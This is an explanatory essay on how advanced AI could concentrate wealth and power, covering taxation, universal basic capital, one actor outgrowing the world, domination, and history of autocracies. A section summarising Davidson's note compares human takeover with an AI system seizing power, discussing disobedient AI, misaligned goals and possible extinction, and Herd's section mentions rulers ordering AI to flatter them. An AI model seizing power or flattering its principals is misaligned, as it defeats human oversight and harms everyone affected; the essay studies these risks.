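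The rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, so the wealth gap would probably keep growing. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 10% a year and the other by 7%, the first family is about sixteen times as rich after a century. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) found a related effect in a model of automation far short of full automation, where replacing workers with machines changes wages and also raises the return on wealth. In the past, a family that fell behind could work its way up again. Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when it happened, or to their heirs, particularly those who kept saving.

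Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines their two main claims, that the labour share will go to zero and that a global tax on capital is then almost the only way to limit inequality. He objects that the debate mixes up several separate issues, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters because AI chips lose about 30% of their value each year, so someone who earns $40 on $100 worth of chips has to spend $30 of it on replacements. Owners are therefore less rich than the capital share suggests. But if machines also make the replacement chips, the $30 doesn't go to workers either.

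More fundamentally, Thompson doubts that property law would stay stable in a world where AI does everything. Growiec and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems come to own most of the capital and human owners become a shrinking part of the economy, but they set aside outright AI takeover when they compare policies. Economic models are poorly suited to assessing Thompson's objection because they usually assume that property rights will remain secure.

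Most people also live outside the countries that build the most advanced AI. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop once equipment no longer needs workers, leaving each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries grew faster than the rest. A country can tax its own rich people but has no power to tax an AI company's owners who live abroad.

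### Cheaper goods

Someone with no capital can still gain if competition makes producers cut their prices. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators outside farming kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations in the decades after the Second World War. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports his estimate that innovators captured about 7% of the value at first and that their profits then eroded by about 20% a year, as patents expired and rivals copied the innovations. At that rate, they would keep less than 1% after ten years. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus made separate estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

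A 2004 Econlib post doubted that the 2.2% figure should be treated as definitive, but found it unsurprising that the number was small. More importantly, some of the other 97.8% went to companies that used the innovations, rather than to ordinary shoppers. If a few people owned those companies as well as the AI, they would receive much of the value that the inventors failed to keep.

The low figure also depends on competitors being able to copy an innovation. Suppose an AI system saves a hospital $10 million a year and costs $1 million to run. Several competing suppliers would push the price down towards $1 million, and the hospital would keep nearly $9 million. A sole supplier could charge $9.9 million. Nordhaus gives the example of the late-1990s internet boom, when investors' valuations made sense if the new companies could keep about 90% of the value they created. That share would have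 made the companies worth an extra $6 trillion, compared with $400 billion at the rate innovators had historically managed. The investors were wrong, but an AI company that nobody could copy might keep a share as large as they expected.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that AI makes lasting market power more likely. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and the people who produce it earn little. Companies that can gather and process huge amounts of it then capture most of the value. In the extreme case, one actor could end up with nearly all the money and market power. But AI developers have the same problem as other producers of information, since rivals can train models on the output of a leading one, and a lasting monopoly would need some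 way to prevent that.

Lower prices also help less when people have to buy things that AI can't make more of. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 50 on rent and the rest on everything else. If its wages fall by half and everything except rent becomes 80% cheaper, rent takes its whole income and it has nothing left for food. With no rent to pay, it would be much better off after the same changes.

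### Taxes and payments to everyone

Governments could tax the gains and hand out the money. If output grew a hundredfold, a tax of 1% would raise as much as the whole economy produces now. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier "as long as democracy lasts", because governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to get them to work hard.

Taxes on wages would raise very little if most income went to capital. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for taxes on AI use, gives a formula from Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the maximum share of national income that a government can raise by taxing labour: (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds. With ε set at 1 for illustration, the maximum is 37.5% of national income when the capital share is 40%, about 9% when it is 90%, and about 1% when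 it is 99%. A government that waited until wages had collapsed would have to raise most of its revenue from other sources.

*Position* favours taxes on consumption as long as people remain the main consumers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other options that Korinek and Lockwood consider, including taxes on capital and computing, public investment funds, and windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits. Another is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on AI services could reduce inequality quickly but would eventually raise almost nothing, because software's share of income would shrink. They expect taxes on computers, robots and other physical capital to work for longer.

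The usual proposal for spending the money is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues point out that giving everybody the same amount leaves the gaps between their incomes as wide as before, and that the tax that pays for it narrows them. The payment also has to grow with capital income, or it will become trivial compared with capital owners' fortunes. Growiec and colleagues expect these owners to lobby for the payment to grow more slowly.

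Owners can also move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other in nearly a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes less than a year. Factories that don't need workers could go almost anywhere, including countries that refuse to cooperate on tax. A tax haven that attracted enough of them might soon be too rich and well armed for other countries to punish. Taxing capital would also slow growth more than it does today, because growth would depend more on saving. Trammell and Patel still think a high tax would be worth it for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

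### Shares for everyone

Instead of taxing owners every year, a government could introduce universal basic capital, which would give each person a right to part of the income from capital. Korinek and Lockwood, whom Growiec and colleagues cite, suggest spreading shares in AI companies widely before anyone knows how much they will be worth. If AI replaced people's jobs, their shares would pay more. If it turned out to be less profitable than expected, they would have lost little and would probably still have their wages.

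These shares would grow with the economy, so nobody would need to keep raising a basic income. But Growiec and colleagues warn that people must not be able to sell them or build up larger holdings. Otherwise, people short of money would sell early, and after a generation a few buyers might own most of the shares again. Governments could acquire the shares through a tax that companies pay in stock instead of cash, an idea that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* attributes to Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz.

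Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers and other people who produce information bargain together over the terms on which AI companies may use it. This might give them some income without a government having to take anything from shareholders. But the plan depends on AI companies still needing what people write and discover, and a company whose AI could do its own research might refuse to bargain.

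Ownership also affects who makes decisions. Trammell and Patel argue that taxing income or spending could make people equally comfortable while leaving a few people in control of production, and that only redistributing capital would spread that control. The redistributed shares would need to carry votes, because a right to dividends alone would leave the same directors in charge.

### Outgrowing the world

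A country or company could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. Suppose one actor produces 5% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Its output relative to everyone else's rises by about 26% a year, so it reaches half of world output after about 13 years and 99% after about 32. By then the rest of the world is also richer, producing about 2.6 times as much as at the start, but it would be in a weak position if the leader made threats.

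The timing is very sensitive to the growth rate. If the leader grows by 10% a year instead, it needs about 45 years to reach half and 115 to reach 99%. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Amodei has suggested 10% to 15% a year for AI-driven growth, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. Cunningham (2025) lists much lower forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth, 0.2% from the International Monetary Fund and 0.4% to 1.3% from the OECD, alongside 30% from the research group Epoch. Part of this gap probably comes from imagining different kinds of AI. Even 30% growth wouldn't produce a dominant actor if everyone shared in it.

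Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a version in which growth speeds up. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. A larger economy then grows faster than a smaller one, so the gap keeps widening. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another unless its share rose above half. Forethought thinks passing half is possible, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies together are already over half.

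Trade might spread the growth before then. An American AI company would earn most by selling its services to places that already have factories and skilled workers. Forethought gives the example of AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. The robots would be in Germany, and if several AI companies were competing, German firms might keep most of the profit. A leading country could refuse to trade, but no country makes everything it needs. Cutting itself off from foreign chip-making equipment would greatly reduce its output at first, though that loss might seem small if its economy were doubling every year.

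Forethought thinks copying by rivals is the most serious obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. If rivals caught up after five years in the example above, the leader would have only about 14% of world output. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought thinks an alliance might do that to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or a small group might do it after a coup. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would be much easier to keep once AI did all the research, because no human researchers could leak them. In that case, even a small country with a long enough head start might outgrow everyone.

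Robots would also need time to build factories. Forethought imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital trying to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. The company would need to double its capital nine times. If rivals will catch up in nine months, it has to double every month, but Forethought estimated that capital would double about once a year just after AI can do all human work. In a later note in the same analysis, Forethought calls faster doubling more plausible if AI has already improved itself a great deal. Shortages of energy, land or minerals could slow everyone down, unless the leader got to space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent.

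Other governments are unlikely to wait 32 years while this happens. They could impose sanctions or threaten war, and a company's own government could break it up or take it over. Forethought deliberately leaves out military responses, but it considers whether an alliance might hold back for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to start, unless a shared ideology or a strong government keeps the group together.

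### What the models leave out

Economists often treat producing wealth and distributing it as separate problems. A standard theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and leaving the rest to markets. Perrier (2026) argues in *Post-AGI Economies* that this result can fail when people have rights that no quantity of goods could replace. The theorem doesn't determine whether having a say in government is one of these rights, but if it is, a generous basic income would not make up for losing it.

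These models also leave out who would decide whether to redistribute the gains. Growiec and colleagues compare tax rates without asking who would set them. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep some power after their work stopped being necessary, perhaps because they could still cause enough destruction to demand a say. A commenter on their essay replied that engineered viruses would threaten people much more than they would threaten a state run by machines. If output grew a hundredfold, a ruler could double everyone's income and still keep 98% of everything produced. The models include nothing that would prevent him from keeping the whole increase instead.

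## Moral arguments: how bad rule by a few would be

A ruler who could keep all the gains from AI might choose to share them, so how bad his rule would be depends partly on what he wants. It also depends on whether people lose something important merely by having to rely on his goodwill. Some moral arguments against concentrated rule rest on the prediction that rulers will do terrible things, but others would apply even to a ruler who never did.

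### Tyranny

80,000 Hours gives two reasons to expect tyranny from a small ruling group. People who are willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and people who start with good intentions lose any incentive to act on them once their power is secure. It cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what unchecked rulers can do.

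Even if very few people are cruel, selection for power can make a cruel ruler much more likely. Suppose 1% of people are malevolent, meaning that they actively want others to suffer, and that a malevolent person is ten times as likely as anyone else to gain control. The chance of a malevolent ruler is then about 9%. If malevolent people are fifty times as likely to gain control, it is about 34%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it probably depends on how the ruler gains power. A coup needs someone who is prepared to threaten or kill people, whereas an elected leader may have risen partly because others found her trustworthy.

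Experiments on whether power makes people worse have mostly involved very small amounts of it. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis asked business students to manage workers in a simulated company. Students who could reward and punish the workers tried to influence them more often, rated their work lower and preferred to keep more distance from them than students without those powers. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral wasn't central to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was. Power may therefore magnify the character a person already has, which would make it even more important who gets power. But these studies provide little evidence about how someone would behave if they ruled for decades and nobody could remove them.

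A well-meaning ruler can also do great harm by mistake. Where many people share power, someone who notices a mistake can vote against it, sue, publish the evidence or move away. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Even a thoughtful ruler would probably have some blind spots. If he had a 95% chance of being right about each of twenty independent moral questions, he would have only a 36% chance of being right about all of them. Democracies have also made terrible moral mistakes, some of which lasted for generations, but their citizens could at least challenge them.

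Deliberate tyranny would support the claim that concentrated rule is worse than no AI, because a ruler who kills or tortures people on a large scale leaves them worse off than they would have been without him, even if he provides advanced medicine. Honest mistakes would support the claim only if they outweighed what people gain from AI. If a ruler cured most diseases and banned a harmless religion, the ban would be a serious mistake, and shared control would probably have been better, but many people would still prefer his world to one without the cures.

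### Domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. He calls this domination. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him spend his days as he likes. The slave can do so only because the master allows it, and the master might change his mind tomorrow. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit uses Nora from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and lets her do almost anything, but law and custom at the time would have let him forbid nearly all of it.

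A law that forces a citizen to pay tax interferes with her, but it doesn't dominate her if she and her fellow citizens control the lawmakers. Pettit therefore objects to a powerful state only if its people can't control it. A ruler with an AI workforce might give everyone a large income, an excellent doctor and complete personal liberty, but he would still dominate them if they couldn't control him. Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. However well the ruler's subjects lived, they would have good reason to avoid offending him.

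Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, if a ruler will almost certainly leave someone alone, that person is almost as free as if the ruler had no power over them. Pettit answers that a slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master, since flattery makes a beating less likely. It seems odd to say that flattery makes a slave freer. But Pettit's argument is mainly about what freedom is, and someone could accept it and still ask how much this kind of freedom is worth.

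Another objection is that nobody has ever been free by Pettit's standard. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of citizens could always gang up on an individual, whatever the constitution says, because constitutions work only while enough people uphold them. If he is right, concentrated rule would worsen domination that already exists, but the change could still be enormous. A ruler with an obedient army of machines would not have to persuade anyone, whereas millions of citizens have to agree before they can gang up on someone, and many of them will have no wish to.

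Welfarists think that what matters in the end is how well people's lives go, so they think dependence on a ruler is bad because it brings fear, humiliation and a risk of abuse. If it brought none of these, they would say, a cure for a child's cancer could easily be worth more than her parents' votes. People sometimes accept fewer political rights to help their families. Millions of migrant workers have taken jobs in the Gulf monarchies, where they have few political rights, because the pay is better than at home. But most of them can eventually leave, which the subjects of a world ruler couldn't do.

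Domination clearly makes concentrated rule worse than shared control, which could provide the same cures and incomes without a master. Whether it also makes concentrated rule worse than no AI depends on how many cures a person would give up to avoid having a master. Dean Ball's view is that no amount of discovery or growth would make up for having one. That position is demanding because it would mean preferring a poor democracy in which many children die to a mild autocracy in which almost none do, however large the difference in deaths.

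There would also be a lot of domination without AI, since most people still couldn't vote out their rulers. Even in democracies, some people are at the mercy of an employer or a violent husband. A ruler who gave everyone an independent income would free many of them from that dependence, but he would hold power over everyone. People who already live under autocracies would mainly lose the chance of ever living in a democracy.

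### Fewer values and less reflection

Even a kind ruler would bring only his own values to decisions about the future. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that about 10,000 to 1,000,000 people should share power if the aim is a future close to the best possible one. This assumes that they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do today.

In the main model, powerholders divide up space after an intelligence explosion. Most are "easygoers", who might want a pleasant life for humans in the Milky Way and don't care much about what happens elsewhere. A few are "bodhisattvas", who have the correct values. Forethought assumes these values involve filling as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. A few others are "rivals", who want the distant galaxies for something incompatible, such as keeping them untouched. If there are B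 bodhisattvas and R rivals, the world achieves B / (B + R) of the possible value.

Suppose bodhisattvas make up a fraction p of the population and rivals a fraction q. With N powerholders picked at random, the expected share of the possible value is

p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one bodhisattva or rival holds power. The middle column below applies the formula to Forethought's example, in which each group makes up 1 in 10,000 people. The last column adds the assumption that one person in a million is a "destroyer" and that a single destroyer would reduce the value to zero.

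| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Adding people helps at first because it raises the chance of including a bodhisattva. Later it brings in rivals just as fast, so the middle column stops rising at 50%. A destroyer might trigger a physical catastrophe that spreads across the universe, or threaten to do so for extortion. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, and finds that over this range, adding powerholders stops helping once there are about 10,000 of them. But it thinks a single person probably couldn't do so much damage, and gives this part of the model less weight.

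A large group of powerholders can also jointly fund things that everyone values slightly. Suppose each person values a unit spent on some shared good at a thousandth of a unit spent on his own projects. If N people each contribute one unit, each gets back the equivalent of N/1,000 units, so the deal is worthwhile only if N is at least 1,000. Forethought thinks the fraction could be as low as a millionth, which would raise the minimum to a million people.

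Some benefits of sharing power more widely require far fewer people. A dictator may be surrounded by flatterers, whereas a few dozen equals who disagree can force each other to think. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come with the first 10 to 100 powerholders. Increasing the number to about 10,000 makes it more likely that at least one will seriously explore unfamiliar moral ideas and find something the others missed.

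These estimates are very uncertain. Forethought estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying guesses for three requirements: a strong enough commitment to doing good (0.1% to 50% of people), the right way of reflecting (10% to 50% of those) and the right starting intuitions (1% to 100% of those). The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four, in which case a handful of randomly chosen rulers would be enough. But real rulers wouldn't be a random sample. Fifty employees who took over the world from one AI company would probably have similar backgrounds and might think alike. Forethought also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of power grabs to select bad people, and thinks the best number of rulers is probably higher than its models suggest.

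Having more powerholders also makes moral trade possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case in which most people want an ordinary sort of utopia in the Milky Way and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible everywhere else. Both can get nearly all they want, but only if the minority has some power to bargain with. Bargaining also creates a risk of threats, which a sole ruler would avoid. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants, and she might carry out the threat.

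This is a case against extreme concentration, but it does little to support democracy. A ruling class of a million would avoid extreme concentration and still exclude more than 99.9% of humanity. The argument also doesn't show that concentrated rule is worse than no AI, because Forethought measures each future against the best possible one, and in its main model nearly all the lost value is in distant galaxies. A future that achieved 0.01% of the possible value might still include a utopia for every human in the Milky Way.

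### The case for a secure ruler

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd (2026) considers artificial superintelligence (ASI) that reliably obeys one person or a small group. He would prefer that nobody build it until people have better plans, but he expects somebody to build it anyway. He thinks one secure ruler may be less dangerous than many people who each control a superintelligence.

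Herd thinks greed, fear and ignorance explain most of the suffering under dictatorships. Past rulers took people's land and labour because they wanted wealth, crushed opponents because losing power could mean torture and death for themselves and their families, and made disastrous decisions because officials told them what they wanted to hear. A ruler with an honest superintelligence and no rivals would have little to fear and could get any fact he asked for. Russian serfdom, one of Herd's main examples, should carry little weight because he says he learned about it entirely by asking AI models.

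Such a ruler could also be generous while giving up almost nothing. Herd believes that nearly everyone wishes other people at least slightly more good than harm, and he thinks that would be enough for a ruler to make everyone rich if doing so took only a single instruction.

More unusually, Herd expects absolute power to improve people. He thinks that competing for power is what corrupts them, and that someone who has already won can relax. People would still criticize the ruler, but they couldn't hurt him, so he could safely ask his AI whether they were right. The AI would flatter him only if he ordered it to, and he would remember giving the order. Over decades or centuries, Herd expects most rulers to come to want other people to be free and happy, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. He accepts that a ruler might still impose personal whims, such as making everyone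 celebrate his own festival for a thousand years.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1% to 10%. He calls an outcome good if the people living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would on the whole approve of it. The horrible outcomes come mainly from rulers who are sadistic or have no empathy. Herd thinks such people are less than 1% of humanity but more common among the powerful. If they were exactly 1%, a 10% chance of a horrible outcome would make them about eleven times as likely as other people to end up in charge. He also worries that decent rulers could make a huge moral mistake and never correct it, for instance by failing to recognise that some AI systems can suffer. There might be vast numbers of such systems, whereas a world without AI would have none.

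Herd compares this with a world in which many people have AI that can invent weapons or build still better AI. To keep everyone safe, defenders would have to win against every kind of weapon, or somebody would have to watch everything people build. He thinks the watcher would have much the same power as a dictator. He doesn't object to publishing the weights of present-day models, and he thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, especially if the public could direct it. His argument therefore counts much more against giving everybody a superintelligence than against shared control through institutions.

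### Replies to the benevolent ruler

Herd developed his view in a debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it, published as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026). cousin_it thinks that a large difference in power itself leads to abuse, and points out that King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. Herd blames the abuse in the Congo on the profits from rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need. cousin_it answers that being useless to a ruler could be worse than being useful, since the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour and that didn't protect them. A ruler who enjoyed being generous might also prefer creatures of his own design to ordinary humans.

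A kind ruler could still impose his religion or ideology on everyone. cousin_it's example is conversion therapy for gay people. Honest advice might not restrain him, because rulers have always liked people who agree with them, and cousin_it expects them to demand AI that agrees with them too. Herd accepts in a footnote that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers and may tell their AI to flatter them as well.

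cousin_it thinks that if several rulers competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would win, since they would have more left for weapons and growth. This seriously limits Herd's argument, which depends on the ruler being secure. Two hostile AI states, or a council whose members fear each other, would have many of the motives that made past rulers dangerous. Herd thinks that even under fierce competition, 1% of a fast-growing economy would make people richer than ever. He also expects the competition to be brief, because someone would win or the rivals would settle into a stable balance.

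One commenter doubts that comfort would make anyone wiser, because people often grow only after something has gone wrong. A three-year-old who got whatever she asked an AI for, and whose mind matured only if she asked it to, probably wouldn't become the best version of herself, and an adult with unlimited power might not either. He could spend centuries amusing himself, or he could ask the AI to change his personality in some strange way and then never want the kind of growth Herd hopes for. Even an honest AI might tell him, correctly, that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Scientologist.

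*Convergence and Compromise* gives similar reasons for doubt. Today's politicians choose advisers who broadly share their views, and ask them how to carry out those views, not whether they are wrong. Forethought also estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of their income if their $16 trillion earns a real return of 5%. Billionaires still find other uses for their money, and a ruler might too, such as collecting more galaxies or building more shrines to himself. Still, 6% of an enormous fortune could make everyone else very rich. A ruler who gave away that little would waste much of what shared control might achieve, but he wouldn't leave people worse off than they would be with no AI.

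The sharpest reply comes from a commenter on Herd's essay, who says Herd has merely shown that powerful people hurt others for pleasure or profit, which is what most of us mean by evil. It isn't very comforting that they wouldn't torture people when doing so would hurt their own interests. Herd answers that profit would no longer matter, because the ruler's AI could already produce anything he wanted. That answer deals fairly well with theft and forced labour, but less well with sexual exploitation, humiliation and the demand for worship, because there the ruler wants other people's submission, which can't be manufactured. Herd thinks a ruler who wasn't very sadistic would prefer partners and subjects who really liked him. But the ruler would struggle to know whether they did, since none of them could safely refuse him.

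Herd's argument is strongest when the ruler can satisfy his wishes without using other people. It makes a materially comfortable life under a single secure ruler seem quite plausible. His estimate of 90% to 99% is much harder to accept, since nobody has observed a person in that position, and Herd says his guesses are unreliable.

### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, asks whether a person who seized the world with AI's help would rule worse than an AI system that seized it for itself. Davidson, also the lead author of the analysis of AI-enabled coups discussed earlier, describes this piece as a rough research note. He begins by comparing a randomly chosen person with a typical AI system. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and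 can monitor it much more closely. The AI models of early 2025 seemed to him kinder and more honest than most people.

But a typical AI system wouldn't seize power, and neither would most people, so the comparison depends on how bad the ones that did would be. Davidson thinks we know roughly what humans want and much less about what future AI will want, so AI's values could lie much further from the average in either direction. Suppose values are scored on a scale where higher is better, and the scores follow a bell curve. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If only those below 30 seize power, the humans who do so score 26 on average and the AI systems score 14. The AI systems that took over would therefore be worse than the humans who did, even though the typical AI would be better than the typical human. These numbers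 are invented, but they follow the reasoning in Davidson's note.

He then partly takes this back, because whether an AI seizes power may depend less on its goals than on whether it respects laws and other people's control. Developers might fail to teach it that respect but still give it fairly good goals. An AI takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI was disobedient, but only moderate evidence that it wanted something terrible.

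Davidson also expects seizing power to attract people with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). He accepts that many such people behave badly to get something and might behave better once they had everything. He worries more about malice, because a human ruler might hurt people out of revenge or for enjoyment. An AI with strange goals would have no such motive, and developers would try not to give it one. He also thinks an AI able to take over would make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them equally well.

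Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. He accepts that future AI might be less kind than the models he describes, because developers may train it mostly on tasks that reward getting results. Several commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* think this is the decisive problem. One says Davidson is right if AI is easy to align, meaning that developers can reliably give it the goals they intend, and wrong if it is hard. Another argues that AI would be much more likely to cause human extinction, since hardly any competent person wants that. A third replies that past conquerors needed other people, and that an unconstrained Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The second commenter points out that even then, the survivors' descendants might one day live in a better world, which extinction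 would make impossible.

Davidson compares two catastrophes, so his ranking doesn't settle whether either is worse than no AI. Someone could agree with it and think both outcomes are better than no AI, or both far worse. Davidson expects even AI systems that seized power to create a lot of value by human standards. If he instead expected them to kill everyone, his ranking would settle the question, because it would imply that human rule is worse than extinction.

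### What decides the verdict

The most important difference in rulers' values is between having no goodwill toward other people and having a little. With advanced AI, a ruler with slight goodwill might leave people healthier and richer than they would be without AI. A ruler with none might take the land and energy people need to live, even if he hated no one. Making a generous ruler more generous would bring his world closer to what shared control could achieve, but someone who cares only about welfare would already prefer his world to one without AI.

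That person can judge a ruler by how he treats people. Someone who thinks self-government is worth more than any amount of welfare doesn't need to know the ruler's character to judge what citizens of today's democracies would lose. Most people probably fall somewhere in between and would have to decide how much illness and poverty they would accept to keep a real say in how they are governed.

Deliberate cruelty could matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. A careless ruler might let people die, but a sadistic one could use AI to keep them alive and suffering, which might be far worse than extinction. Herd estimates the chance of truly horrible outcomes at 1% to 10%, and a person could reasonably accept concentrated rule at 1% but reject it at 10%.

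## History: how people fared under unaccountable rule

Past autocracies are the best available check on guesses about how a future ruler would behave. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Some of these regimes made their people rich and others let them starve, so a few famous examples can support almost any conclusion.

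Most research compares autocracies with democracies that had access to much the same medicines, machines and crops. This is more like comparing AI controlled by a few people with AI under shared control than comparing it with no AI. A more direct test of whether AI controlled by a few would be worse than no AI would compare how people lived before and after an unaccountable ruler gained a large new source of wealth. The discovery of oil is the closest example.

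### Incomes and child deaths

Democracies are on average much richer than autocracies, but this may be because rich countries are more likely to stay democratic. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) tries to isolate the effect of democracy, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. The data include 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves back.

Countries tend to democratize just after a slump, so a simple before-and-after comparison would start from an unusually bad year. Their main equation corrects for this:

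y(t) = β × D(t) + γ₁ × y(t−1) + … + γ₄ × y(t−4) + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of GDP per head, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 for an autocracy. The four previous years of GDP control for the slump, and the country effect controls for lasting differences such as geography. The estimate of β, the gain in the first year, is 0.787%. The γs add up to about 0.963, so most of each year's gain carries over into the next. The long-run gain is therefore 0.787 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21%, with a margin of error from roughly 7% to 35%. Two other methods, one of which uses democracy's tendency to spread through a region in waves, gave estimates of 20% to 25%.

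A 20% increase is small compared with the raw gap between $2,074 per person in autocracies and $8,149 in democracies. It would raise the lower figure to only about $2,500, which is why Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) concludes that democracy explains hardly any of the difference.

The true effect may be smaller still. In *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, Eberhardt (2022) let the effect vary between countries and found an average of about 10%. The regional-wave result lost statistical significance when he dropped between 3% and 7% of the observations, while his own result held up until he dropped about a third.

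All these estimates rely on official statistics, which autocrats can falsify more easily than democratic leaders can. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP with satellite measurements of light at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did, and he estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute, an autocracy that grew by 2% would report 2.7%. After twenty years, it would report total growth of 70% when the true figure was 49%. Studies that use official figures may therefore understate how much democracy adds to growth.

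The number of people who share power within an autocracy also seems to matter. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates autocracies run through a party, army or legislature from personalist ones, in which a single ruler or a tiny elite decides. Average yearly growth was 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in the institutional autocracies and 1.37% in the personalist ones. If a democracy and a personalist country started with the same income and grew at those rates for fifty years, the democracy's income would multiply by 3.3 and the personalist country's would double, leaving its people 40% poorer than those in the democracy. That pattern would count against concentrated rule compared with shared control, but in its favour compared with no growth.

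The personalist result is tentative because the paper has not yet been peer reviewed and only three of its seven main combinations of measures show a clear penalty. The measures also differ widely on which regimes are personalist, and they do not all classify Mao's China the same way. But where the paper finds a penalty for autocracy, it falls on personalist regimes, which are the closest to rule by a few people with AI.

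Average income can rise while most people gain nothing, so child deaths may be a better measure of how ordinary people fare. In the data Acemoglu and colleagues used, about 77 children per 1,000 births died in autocracies and 33 in democracies. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006) that democracy itself had little or no effect on child deaths. Earlier studies had often left out autocracies with good health records because those countries published few statistics.

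Masayuki Kudamatsu found a result more favourable to democracy in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2012). He compared children born to the same mother before and after her country democratized, which removes most differences between families. Infant deaths fell by about 1.2 percentage points, or 12%. This gain is substantial, but much smaller than the gains from medicine in the same era. Worldwide, the share of children who die before age five fell from about 9% in 1990 to under 4% in 2022, and it fell in most autocracies too.

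### Famine and mass killing

The claim that people would be better off without AI depends less on these averages than on how often unaccountable rule ends in disaster. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that famines are usually cheap to prevent, and that a government facing elections and a free press has a strong reason to pay for prevention. China had neither when famine killed an estimated 15 to 45 million people around 1959 to 1961.

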